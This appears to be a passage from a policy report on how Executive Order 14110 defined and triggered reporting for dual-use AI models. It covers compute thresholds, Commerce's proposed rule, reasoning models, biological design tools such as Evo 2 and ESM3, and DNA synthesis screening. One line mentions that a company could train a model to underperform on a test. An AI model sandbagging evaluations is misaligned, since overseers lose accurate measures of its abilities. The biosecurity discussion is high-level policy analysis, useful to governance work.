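No model released during the order's 448 days has an estimated training compute above the trigger. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, four weeks after the order's revocation. The reporting duty also covered planned and ongoing training, so xAI may have had to report Grok 3 while the order was in force.

Some of these figures could easily be wrong by enough to change whether a model meets the trigger. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch checked this method against models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were too low by that factor, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10^26, above the trigger. An example in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of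 GPT-4.5's main training at about $200 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. Together these figures suggest nearly 3 × 10^26 operations for GPT-4.5, more than four times the number in the table.

GPT-5 was probably below the trigger, though this also depends on rough estimates. Epoch AI believes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about three times its compute, or roughly 6 × 10^25 operations. If that is true of GPT-5, and the reporting rule had still been in force in August 2025, it would have covered Grok 3 but not GPT-5, a stronger model.

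Epoch's list stops in mid-2025, so it has no estimates for the models of 2026, including Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, whose reported cyber abilities come closest to the order's example. In its 2025 article, Epoch forecast that OpenAI's next flagship would use more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders also have fewer ways to estimate the training compute of the newest models. Epoch doesn't apply its test-score method to models trained to reason at length, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use when answering. It gives no figure for o1 or o3, but judges that both probably exceeded 10^25.

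The trigger could also have covered models that the definition would leave out. Epoch believes that the video generators Sora, from OpenAI, and Veo 2 and Veo 3, from Google, probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. A successor trained with ten times as much compute could pass the trigger and still fail the definition's condition that a model be applicable across a wide range of contexts. If the trigger replaced the definition, the developer would have to report that model.

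### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department first applied the reporting duty through a compulsory survey. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent the survey to companies it understood to be developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Recipients did not have to decide whether they were covered, because the bureau had already decided. It did not later name the companies or explain its choice.

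A permanent system needed a rule that companies could apply themselves. The bureau proposed one on September 11, 2024 (Federal Register, volume 89, page 73612). It explained that it intended the requirements to apply to dual-use foundation models that meet the department's technical conditions, which is the narrowing reading. Its request for comments also described a "dual-use foundation model training run" of more than 10^26 operations as the trigger for a report.

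The binding text at the end of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required a notice from anyone who conducts "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations", or plans to within six months. That clause doesn't mention danger, size or generality. The term "dual-use foundation models" appears later, in the list of topics for the bureau's follow-up questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A separate paragraph defines the term as section 3(k) of the order does.

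The trigger determined which companies had to report, and the definition determined what the government would ask them about. This is close to treating compute as evidence. The arrangement also covered companies with large but apparently harmless models, because the bureau could ask about matters beyond the listed topics. Courts generally give a rule's binding text more weight than its preamble, so a company that relied on the preamble and did not report a harmless model would have taken a considerable risk.

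Whether the trigger covered the wrong models depends partly on why the bureau wanted the reports. Because Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, the bureau had to connect the reports with national defence. It wanted to know whether American companies were building models that the defence industry could use, whether those models were reliable, and how well their developers protected them from attack. It also wanted warning of what enemies might do with such models, the only one of these purposes that matches the capability test. Someone worried about weapons would consider it a mistake to cover a powerful but harmless model, but a report on that model would still help an official studying the defence industry.

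The proposal also settled some questions about how to count operations. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third would count as two operations, consistent with the factor of six in the formula. Counting them as one would have halved every total. "Training" included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. But the rule's trigger applied to a training run, while the order's applied to a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the order's trigger, but neither company's run exceeds the rule's.

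The burden would have been small for companies of this size. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them rich technology companies. It expected the survey to take new respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that comes to about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The bureau also said the trigger was above the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use".

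Commenters had until October 11, 2024, to respond. The Center for Data Innovation wanted the bureau to replace the compute trigger with a measure of performance. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He wanted broader quarterly reports that would give a truer picture of companies' red-team results, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, and a registry of large collections of chips. The employee channel would have dealt with a weakness of any rule that relies on a company's account of its own model.

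AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as not final in November 2024. Two months later, Trump revoked the order that the rule would have carried out, and there is no sign that the bureau issued a final version. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so the government could still have demanded such information from companies, but the order no longer required it to.

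### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler offer the fullest defence of the trigger, but they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". More training compute usually reduces a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Lower loss usually comes with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise.

They still prefer compute for the first step. A developer can easily calculate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check how much a customer used without seeing the model. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular test, but using less compute with the same training methods makes the model worse. Because 10^26 operations cost tens of millions of dollars, the trigger also leaves out universities and start-ups.

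Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only to decide which models deserve attention, and then to use capability tests to decide what safeguards the developer needs. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a pollutant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. On this view, the trigger and the definition were meant to differ, because the trigger selects models for examination and the capability test is the examination.

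The order had the first stage but only part of the second. Companies had to hand over their test results, but no official had to judge from them whether a model met section 3(k), and a company could not seek an exemption by proving its model harmless. The European Union's AI Act, which Heim and Koessler also discuss, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but lets the developer argue that its model does not.

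The lack of a way for models to exit the rule does limited harm when the rule only requires reporting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds on the ground that registering too many models creates, at worst, some unnecessary paperwork, while giving the government a much better view of the field. The paper accepts that a rule restricting how companies release their models would need careful cost-benefit analysis.

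Regulators who use compute as a filter must also decide how high to set it. Heim and Koessler distinguish models above, at, and below the current frontier, which they estimated in 2024 to lie between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU set its threshold at the bottom of that range and the White House at the top. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator should choose 10^26 only if it believes that no existing model has worrying abilities, even after its developer has improved it in every known way. That belief was defensible in October 2023, when the largest known models had used about a fifth of the trigger amount.

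A fixed compute threshold would not stay right for long, but it is hard to say whether it should be raised or lowered. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But those methods, along with cheaper chips, also bring more and more small developers over any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should re-examine the number at least every couple of months. The Commerce Department kept 10^26 in its proposal, more than ten months after the order.

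### Hooker's case against the trigger

Hooker's central complaint is that neither the order nor any similar law explains why 10^26 marks a change in danger. She doubts that anyone could, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She calls a threshold that is too high "decorative", and as of July 2024 she could find no model in use that exceeded this one.

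Later estimates support her last point for the whole time the order was in force. The defenders reply that the drafters were aiming at future models and so expected an empty list in 2024. But a model that met the definition in 2024 with less compute than the threshold would have been exempt from the reporting duty, and the empty list looks harmless only because there is no evidence that such a model existed.

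Her evidence that size is a poor guide comes largely from a public ranking of open models. Among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, the best daily scores rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. She also notes that Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

These comparisons use parameter counts, but the trigger is based on training compute. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations, only about five times as many as for Llama 3 8B. Most of the advantage that Hooker's example attributes to clever design came from training the smaller model for longer. The rest is still a counterexample to the idea that more compute always produces a better model, but both models are at least 26 times below the trigger, and it's uncertain how much the example applies to models near it.

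Hooker is more persuasive about how to count compute. A company may combine several models, each well below the trigger, into one product, and the order doesn't specify whether to add up their compute. Each additional language in a multilingual model requires more training compute, which brings the model closer to the trigger without making it more dangerous. Techniques such as letting a model search a database or giving it an entire book along with the question add almost nothing to training compute but can make the model considerably more capable.

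She also objects that a model with safety training counts the same as one without. This objection is weaker against Executive Order 14110, whose definition deliberately ignores safeguards because others can easily remove them.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that compute thresholds give developers one more incentive to find ways of using less compute. The incentive exists, but it must be tiny compared with the one developers already have, which is to save money. A company that halves the compute of a $70 million training run saves $35 million, while the Commerce Department's rule would have required an email each quarter and some weeks of staff time. The argument would be much stronger against a threshold that triggered expensive safety measures.

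Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that changes with each year's models, and add an index of several risk measures. Heim and Koessler accept much of her criticism of compute as a proxy but think she misjudges its purpose. They disagree mainly about whether a filter that is only roughly right, and only for a while, is better than no filter. For a reporting duty that affects at most 15 companies, Heim and Koessler seem to have the stronger argument, at least for 2024.

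### What reasoning models changed

Both papers appeared shortly before OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers train it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones.

According to Epoch AI, developers until then usually used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the original run on a large body of text, as for all later training. The new methods made later training much more valuable. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now match the result with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate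 from limited data and varies from test to test.

The trigger was only about five times GPT-4's training compute. If the estimate is right, a model pre-trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and then taught to reason could match an older-style model pre-trained with 2 × 10^26. Only the developer of the older-style model would have to report.

Heim and Koessler expected better methods to help only gradually, and thought later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Strictly speaking, that forecast has held, since OpenAI's generations have usually been about 100 times apart in compute and a factor of ten is half a generation. But that was enough to undermine a trigger set so close to the existing models.

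Their advice on counting compute has held up less well. They recommended measuring only pre-training because later training took so little compute, the known relationships between compute and ability concerned pre-training, and repeated measurement would burden everyone who modifies a model. But compute for reasoning training then grew very quickly, by one estimate that Epoch cites, tenfold every four months. At that rate, later training that began with 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training would match it after eight months. Epoch did not expect such growth to last much more than a year.

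*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of pre-training compute. That may be true when a customer adapts a finished model, but it is no longer true of the leading developers' own work. The Commerce Department's proposal counted reinforcement learning as training, so it would have handled this change better than the method Heim and Koessler recommended.

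The new methods only partly vindicate Hooker. She was right that techniques outside pre-training would change what models can do, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, probably with less compute. Other very large models also did not clearly outperform smaller ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. But Epoch attributes GPT-5's smaller size to a shortage of time, suitable training data and compute for experiments, and thinks OpenAI would have used more compute if it could. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Capable models were still expensive to develop, but more of the spending went to experiments and shorter runs that the trigger did not count.

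*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by Transformer, predicted that dangerous abilities would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Among models with public compute estimates, GPT-5 is evidence against this prediction. OpenAI applied its first High label for biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, a month before GPT-5. It has not published that system's training compute, but if it was similar to that of other leading models at the time, it was also below the trigger.

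Reasoning models also use more computing each time they answer, which measures of training compute don't count. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in this computing, known as inference, improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual computing for each answer would have an effective training compute of 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. It would then perform like a model above the trigger, although its actual training compute was a hundred times below it.

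Ord warns against relying too much on this formula. Many ways of using extra inference stop helping after a point, and getting further takes skilled researchers a lot of work. The user also pays for the extra computing every time, so a small group of criminals could not run the improved version for long, although a government could. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. That would cover many more models, and companies would again have to argue about what counts as such training.

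Extra inference helps most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. This includes attacks on software, because an exploit either works or fails and the attacker can try again. Extra inference should help much less with a laboratory procedure that takes a week to show whether it has worked. The trigger is therefore likely to miss more models that can break into computers than models that can help someone make a pathogen.

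## Specialised biological models

The order set a lower reporting threshold for biology than for any other field. Under section 4.2(b), developers had to report models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The definition in section 3(k) excludes nearly all models near the biological threshold, most of which are not chatbots.

A biological design tool is a specialised model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. Language-modelling methods suit DNA and proteins because both are long strings in a small alphabet, with four letters for DNA and twenty amino acids for proteins. By guessing billions of hidden pieces of these strings in training, a model learns which strings living things tend to use, and it can then write new ones.

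EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes a harmless example involving the start-up's protein model of the same name. The company's scientists gave the model part of the structure of green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow, and had it write complete proteins. They made and tested 96 designs and found a dim one unlike anything in nature. They then had the model continue from that design and tested 96 more. The best glowed about as brightly as natural fluorescent proteins but shared only 58 percent of its sequence with the closest known one.

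The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how well variants of the virus would spread and escape immunity, which helped them develop vaccines faster. Someone trying to make a more dangerous virus could use the same predictions. The review also cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

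### Running the tools through the definition

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, designs new protein shapes by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. ESM3 models the sequence, structure and function of proteins together. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, analyses and generates DNA sequences.

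The table also includes xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, and the smaller version of Evo 2. Most of the figures come from *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues. The compute for the smaller Evo 2 is calculated from its parameter and token counts.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute, in operations | Generally self-supervised? | Meets the parameter floor? | Meets the generality conditions? |
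|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Not listed, probably far below 10 billion | Below 10^23 | Mostly not | Almost certainly not | No |
| RFdiffusion | Not listed, probably far below 10 billion | Not listed | Arguably | Almost certainly not | No |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Evo 2, larger version | 40.3 billion | 2.25 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
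| Evo 2, smaller version | 6.5 billion | 9.4 × 10^22 | Yes | No | Probably not |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The order's minimum of tens of billions of parameters by itself excludes most biological models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Evo 2 and xTrimo's 100-billion-parameter model are among the few exceptions. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that leading specialised tools such as AlphaFold use about a tenth of the training compute of the leading protein language models, which learn from sequences much as a chatbot learns from text.

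The self-supervision condition makes less difference. An appendix on biological design in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) lists three common training objectives, all of them forms of self-supervision: predicting the next token, filling in hidden tokens and restoring corrupted ones. AlphaFold 2 is the main exception in the appendix's table, because it learned largely from structures determined in the laboratory, which serve as labels. Section 3(k) requires only that a model "generally" use self-supervision, so it is arguable whether AlphaFold 2 meets this condition, but it fails two others.

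The generality conditions exclude AlphaFold and RFdiffusion because both were trained on protein data and are useful only for work on proteins. RFdiffusion, for example, can't write a letter or find a software flaw.

### Large models that fail on breadth

ESM3, the larger Evo 2 model and xTrimoPGLM-100B all meet the definition's minimum parameter count, even if that minimum is read as 30 billion, so only the requirements for broad training data and a wide range of uses exclude them.

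Specialised biological models arguably count as broad. Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and the other main branches of life. They call it a "biological foundation model" and stress its general abilities over any single task. Without further training, it can estimate whether a mutation in a human gene is likely to cause disease, predict which genes a bacterium needs to survive, and write DNA that resembles a yeast chromosome. Biologists would say these tasks span a wide range of contexts, as the order's definition requires.

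The ordinary meaning of section 3(k) still suggests that specialised biological models fall outside the definition. The definition requires breadth without naming a field, and its drafters borrowed most of the wording from a description of models like GPT-3, which can summarise a contract and write a program. Evo 2, by comparison, does many things within one subject. Halstead raises the same problem with the European Union's AI Act, which regulates "general-purpose" models, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Halstead observes that some biological tools perform many biological tasks but still far fewer than GPT-4, and that some potentially risky ones do not perform a wide range of tasks at all.

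That second group matters most for the definition. Even a generous reading of "wide range" would include only the most versatile biological models and leave out a model that does one dangerous thing very well. Nothing suggests that versatility makes a biological tool more dangerous.

### The biology trigger and its puzzle

The biology trigger seems designed to make up for this, but it fits badly with the definition. The three possible readings of the compute trigger also lead to very different results for biological models.

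If the trigger narrowed the definition, so that a model had to meet both, the drafters' special rule for biology would cover almost no models, because a model would have to be trained on both "broad data" and "primarily biological sequence data". If "broad" could mean broad within biology, at most ESM3, Evo 2 and xTrimoPGLM-100B would qualify, and only if they were also applicable across a wide range of contexts and passed the capability test.

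Treating compute as evidence does no better. A very large training run is some evidence that a model is capable, but it is no evidence that a model trained on proteins is useful outside biology. Later testing could not show that breadth either.

The biology trigger has a real effect only under the remaining reading, in which a company reports any model above the threshold, whether or not the model meets the definition. Courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every part of a text some effect, so the biology trigger is probably the best argument for reading the whole of section 4.2(b) this way. Outside analysts read it this way at the time. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* treated models above 10^23 as reportable, and Halstead did the same. Even under this reading, a company whose only model is a protein model, or any other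 model outside the definition, has nothing to report.

The parameter floor also matters more here than it does for chatbots, because DNA data is so plentiful that a small model can reach 10^23 operations. At six operations per parameter per token, a model trained on the 9.3 trillion letters used for Evo 2 would pass that threshold with only about 1.8 billion parameters. A protein model needs to be larger, because there is less protein data. Epoch AI put the known stock at about 7 billion sequences, or roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, so a model trained on all of them once would need about 12 billion parameters to pass.

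Whether the smaller Evo 2 crosses the trigger depends on which parameter count is used. Brixi and colleagues call it a 7-billion-parameter model but list 6.5 billion in its specifications. With 2.4 trillion tokens, the rounded figure gives 1.01 × 10^23 operations, just above the trigger, and the listed figure gives 9.4 × 10^22, just below.

### How many models were near the line

In a 2024 study of nearly a hundred biological sequence models, Epoch AI found one above the order's compute threshold. That model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was trained on 768 Nvidia chips in the first half of 2023 and used about six times the threshold amount. More than a dozen others were below the threshold by less than a factor of ten.

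The only model above the threshold was Chinese, so the threshold probably covered no American model when Epoch counted. The Commerce Department later proposed to apply the duty to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, residents and organisations and anyone located in the country. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler still reported only one model above the threshold, relying on Epoch's study, although EvolutionaryScale had by then announced ESM3, which exceeded it about tenfold.

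Halstead counted three, adding ESM3 and Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model that Meta trained mostly on scientific text. Galactica's training took more than 10^23 operations, but Epoch AI had concluded that it probably did not qualify, because protein and gene databases made up a minority of its training data. The two counts therefore differ partly because Halstead and Epoch AI read the word "primarily" differently.

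The order doesn't explain how to measure what a model was "primarily" trained on. A developer could compare the tokens or the compute devoted to each kind of data, and the two methods might give different answers. Suppose a company trains a general language model with 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^23 to train it on genetic sequences. The biological stage is twice the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, but it is only 2 percent of the total, so the model is not primarily biological. Epoch AI found a small real example, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that researchers had fine-tuned on instructions about proteins.

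Epoch AI considered the main gap in the biological trigger to be that it exempted general models trained partly on biological data. A foundation model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses about 10 trillion tokens. Its developer could include every known protein sequence, and these would still make up only about an eighth of the data. The model would be below the general trigger, and the biological trigger would not apply because the data would not be primarily biological. Epoch thought such a model might match or surpass smaller models trained only on biology.

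Section 3(k) treats the two kinds of model in the opposite way. The mixed model has broad data, many uses and probably enough parameters, so it would meet the definition if it passed the capability test. Yet its developer would not have to report it under either trigger. Evo 2 used 22 times the compute that required a report, but it probably could not meet the definition, however dangerous it became.

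The phrase "biological sequence data" excludes some tools. RFdiffusion works mainly with protein structures, so the trigger might not apply to it at any scale. In Epoch's 2026 survey, small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories, and its most common data source is ChEMBL, a database of drug-like chemicals. Small-molecule tools could be relevant to chemical weapons, which section 3(k) names alongside biological ones, but the order set no lower trigger for chemistry.

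How long the trigger would have covered so few models depends on how quickly the training compute of biological models grows. Epoch's 2024 study found that it had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over six years. At that rate, a series of models starting at a tenth of the trigger would cross it in about a year. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, later looked at over 360 models and found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, then a notable slowdown. Epoch estimates that the training compute of the leading protein models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. At that rate, the same tenfold increase would take about 21 months. The estimate is sensitive to which models count as leading, and many developers publish too little to calculate their models' compute.

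### What the proposed rule did with biology

The binding text of the Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal left out the order's separate compute threshold for models trained on biological data, although law firms and news outlets gave conflicting accounts of this. Its only compute threshold for models is 10^26 operations. ESM3 was trained with less than 1/90 of that amount, and the larger Evo 2 with 1/44.

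The preamble explains the omission and probably the confusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote there that it had included the order's technical conditions, which suggests that the lower trigger survived. But it then added that biological models above 10^23 operations "will be addressed in a separate survey", so it still meant to collect reports on them.

A survey had some advantages over a general rule in this field. Officials would have chosen the recipients, as in the bureau's first survey, and could have based the choice on what a developer's tools do. A general rule would have left hundreds of laboratories to work out for themselves whether their data were "primarily" biological. But a survey reaches only the developers officials already know about, and there is no public sign that the bureau ever sent this one.

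A final version of the rule might also have left a gap. If the bureau had issued it before the survey, a developer could have argued that permanent conditions had replaced the order's interim figures, including the biology trigger.

The bureau's proposal defines "company" to include academic institutions and research centres. This hardly matters for models trained with 10^26 operations, which only rich technology companies can afford, but it would have mattered a great deal in biology, where universities build most of the models.

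### The case that the definition missed the more serious danger

The strongest reason to worry about the exclusion is the difference between helping beginners and helping experts. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) argues that language models may lower the barriers to misuse, because they can explain existing knowledge and guide people through laboratory work. It also argues that biological design tools, especially combined with language models, could raise the "ceiling of harm", meaning the worst that a biological weapon could do.

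The order's weapons example covers only the first of these effects, because it is limited to "non-experts". A tool that let a trained virologist produce a pathogen worse than any known one might still meet the capability test, because the order's list of examples is not exhaustive. However, it would not meet the generality conditions.

Making the worst attacks deadlier could matter more than increasing the number of people able to carry one out. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot that doubled the number of potential attackers would double the expected harm if nothing else changed. A design tool that left that number the same but made the worst attack ten times as deadly could raise the expected harm by as much as ten times. The actual comparison depends on how much each kind of model helps attackers, and there is much less evidence about design tools than about chatbots.

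Genome models below the parameter floor can already do original design. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* describes Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.7 million microbial genomes. Training it took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, an eighth of the biology trigger. The survey also covers megaDNA, which was trained on viruses that infect bacteria and can generate synthetic genomes for such viruses. These are tens of thousands of letters long and share many features with natural ones.

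*Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, published in 2025, describes using Evo to write new genes. In bacteria, genes with related functions tend to sit near each other, so the researchers gave the model a stretch of DNA as context, and it wrote genes whose functions matched those found in similar surroundings in nature. They also introduced Evo 1.5, which had 50 percent more training and by the same arithmetic would still be under a fifth of the trigger. Brixi and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, concluded from this work that DNA can function without significantly resembling natural sequences.

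Evo 2 writes longer and better sequences. When researchers had it generate a complete set of genes for a simple bacterium, nearly 70 percent of the genes matched known protein families, up from 18 percent with the earlier model. They checked this with software and did not grow an organism from the result. Resembling natural genes does not prove that a genome works, and the projects described here involved bacteria, yeast and harmless proteins. They show that small models can design biological parts, but not that any of these models could design a dangerous pathogen.

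As a precaution, Brixi and colleagues excluded from Evo 2's training data all viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, including every virus that infects people. Tests suggested that this worked. Evo 2 predicted the DNA of such viruses poorly, its scores did not correlate with how well mutated viral proteins functioned, and the sequences it generated for human viral proteins were effectively random.

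They also warned that further training on a specific task might undo this, and they published the model's parameters. The modification clause was written for this situation, in which a skilled outsider could perhaps restore what the developers left out. But the clause extends only the capability test. A retrained Evo 2 would still be a model of DNA, so the generality conditions would exclude it even if retraining had made it dangerous.

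Few other developers take such precautions. In Epoch's 2026 survey, 3.2 percent of the models had any documented safeguard and 2.5 percent had a documented risk assessment. Large chatbots account for over half of the models with safeguards, and only 1.4 percent of the remaining biological models had one. Epoch did not test whether the safeguards work. Many of these models presumably need none. For example, a tool that predicts whether a drug will bind to an enzyme poses little danger. Still, the low rate of risk assessment means that hardly anyone has checked which of the tools are harmless.

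Epoch adapted its nine categories from a risk index by RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Epoch considers models that predict the properties of pathogens particularly relevant to biosecurity. This category is much smaller than protein engineering, and a definition based on breadth or size cannot distinguish its models from the rest.

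### Reasons to leave these tools out

Defenders of the definition can reply that biological tools are hard to use. Halstead wrote that beginners were unlikely to use them successfully because they require both scientific knowledge and programming skill. He added that thousands of people could already make viruses without AI. On this view, the tools mostly help people who were already capable, and an order concerned with amateurs could reasonably focus on chatbots.

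This reply is weaker than it was. Halstead expected general-purpose systems to take over the difficult part by interpreting a plain-language request, choosing and running a biological tool, and explaining the results. He judged the systems of the time too immature to do this for a beginner. By 2026, Epoch was listing research agents that operate biological tools as a separate category. The general model operating the tool would meet the generality conditions, and a definition that covered it would cover the component that lets amateurs use the tool. It would not address experts, who can run the tool themselves.

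The burden on science is a better reason not to cover all biological tools. Universities produce the vast majority of published biological models, and about a fifth of the models in Epoch's survey are fine-tuned copies of others, most often of ESM-2, an earlier relative of ESM3. The bureau's rule would have required a few weeks of staff time a year, which Google would hardly notice but a laboratory with four doctoral students would. Covering all biological tools would burden hundreds of such groups, and Halstead thinks most of the tools pose limited risks.

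This argument is much weaker against the biology trigger than against a broader definition. A training run of 10^24 operations costs millions of dollars, according to Epoch, so the few developers above the line could afford some paperwork. The better objection to the trigger is that compute may be a poor guide to danger in biology. Epoch thinks that progress depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, especially for abilities related to misuse. Halstead calls the link between compute and risk an open question and expects it to be less reliable than it is for chatbots, because biological tools differ so much from one another.

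EvolutionaryScale reports that larger versions of ESM3 solve harder design problems, such as building a protein around atoms in specified positions, which is some evidence that compute tracks capability. But comparing three sizes of one model doesn't show that compute is a good way to compare a protein designer with a genome model, and the company has reason to emphasise scale because it sells access to its largest model. Regulators could perhaps use compute to rank models within a single family, but not to judge whether ESM3 is more dangerous than a far smaller tool trained on viruses.

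Regulators would also struggle to apply the capability test to these models. A tester can check a chatbot's answers against what experts already know. Testing a design tool might require producing a new dangerous design and then making the organism to see whether it works, which Halstead considers costly and too risky. He recommends that governments instead review published research for signs of dangerous abilities, without publishing their findings.

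### Section 4.4 and the separate track for biology

The order's wording suggests that its drafters knowingly left biological tools out of the definition in section 3(k). Section 4.4, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, refers to "generative AI models trained on biological data" and "the types of AI models" that may present such risks, but never uses the term "dual-use foundation model". If the drafters had believed that the definition covered these models, they would probably have used the defined term.

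Section 4.4 also ordered studies before any regulation. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to report to the president on which types of model might create these risks and how the government should oversee their training, publication and use. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. It was to assess how AI could increase or reduce biological risks, and whether the government's data on pathogens should be available for training models. The National Academies published the study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

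The most concrete measure was in Section 4.4, which told the White House science office to set up a framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Someone who designs a gene on a computer usually has to order the physical DNA from one of these companies. Under the framework, they would screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who was buying. Agencies that fund biological research would require the scientists they fund to buy only from companies that follow the framework.

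Screening has an advantage over a definition of models because it applies regardless of which tool produced the design, how many parameters the tool has or whether its developer lives in the United States. It also leaves harmless research almost untouched. If the drafters thought about biology this way, they had little reason to stretch section 3(k) to fit AlphaFold.

Halstead pointed out two weaknesses in this approach. The screening requirement applied only to researchers with federal money, so privately funded ones could still buy from a company that did not screen. Design tools may also come to produce dangerous sequences that do not resemble any known pathogen, and screening orders against a list would not catch them. The tools that section 3(k) excludes are the ones most likely to weaken the safeguard that was supposed to make the exclusion acceptable. Halstead thought screening should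 become mandatory for all research on viruses and improve as the tools do.

The government was still gathering basic information when the order ended. In October 2024, a month after the Commerce Department set biological models aside for a separate survey, NIST's US AI Safety Institute published a request for information on the safe development of chemical and biological AI models. It accepted comments until December 3. Seven weeks later, Trump revoked the order, including section 4.4.

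## Open-weight models

Once Brixi and colleagues had published Evo 2's parameters, they could no longer control what others trained the model to do, and the same is true of every open-weight model. None of Section 3(k)'s conditions concerns release, so the same criteria applied to GPT-4, which OpenAI kept private, and Llama 2, which Meta put online.

Leaving release out of the definition makes sense if the definition only has to describe what a model can do, because releasing a model's weights does not change its abilities. Release affects who can use those abilities and whether the developer can later withdraw access. The order addressed release separately, in the reporting requirements of section 4.2(a) and the study that section 4.6 ordered.

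### Reporting on a model that anyone can download

Some of the reporting requirements in section 4.2(a) make sense for open-weight models. Companies had to describe their training and how they protected it against sophisticated threats. This protection matters at least as much for an open model as for a closed one, because if a saboteur tampered with the training, everyone who downloaded the model would get the damaged version.

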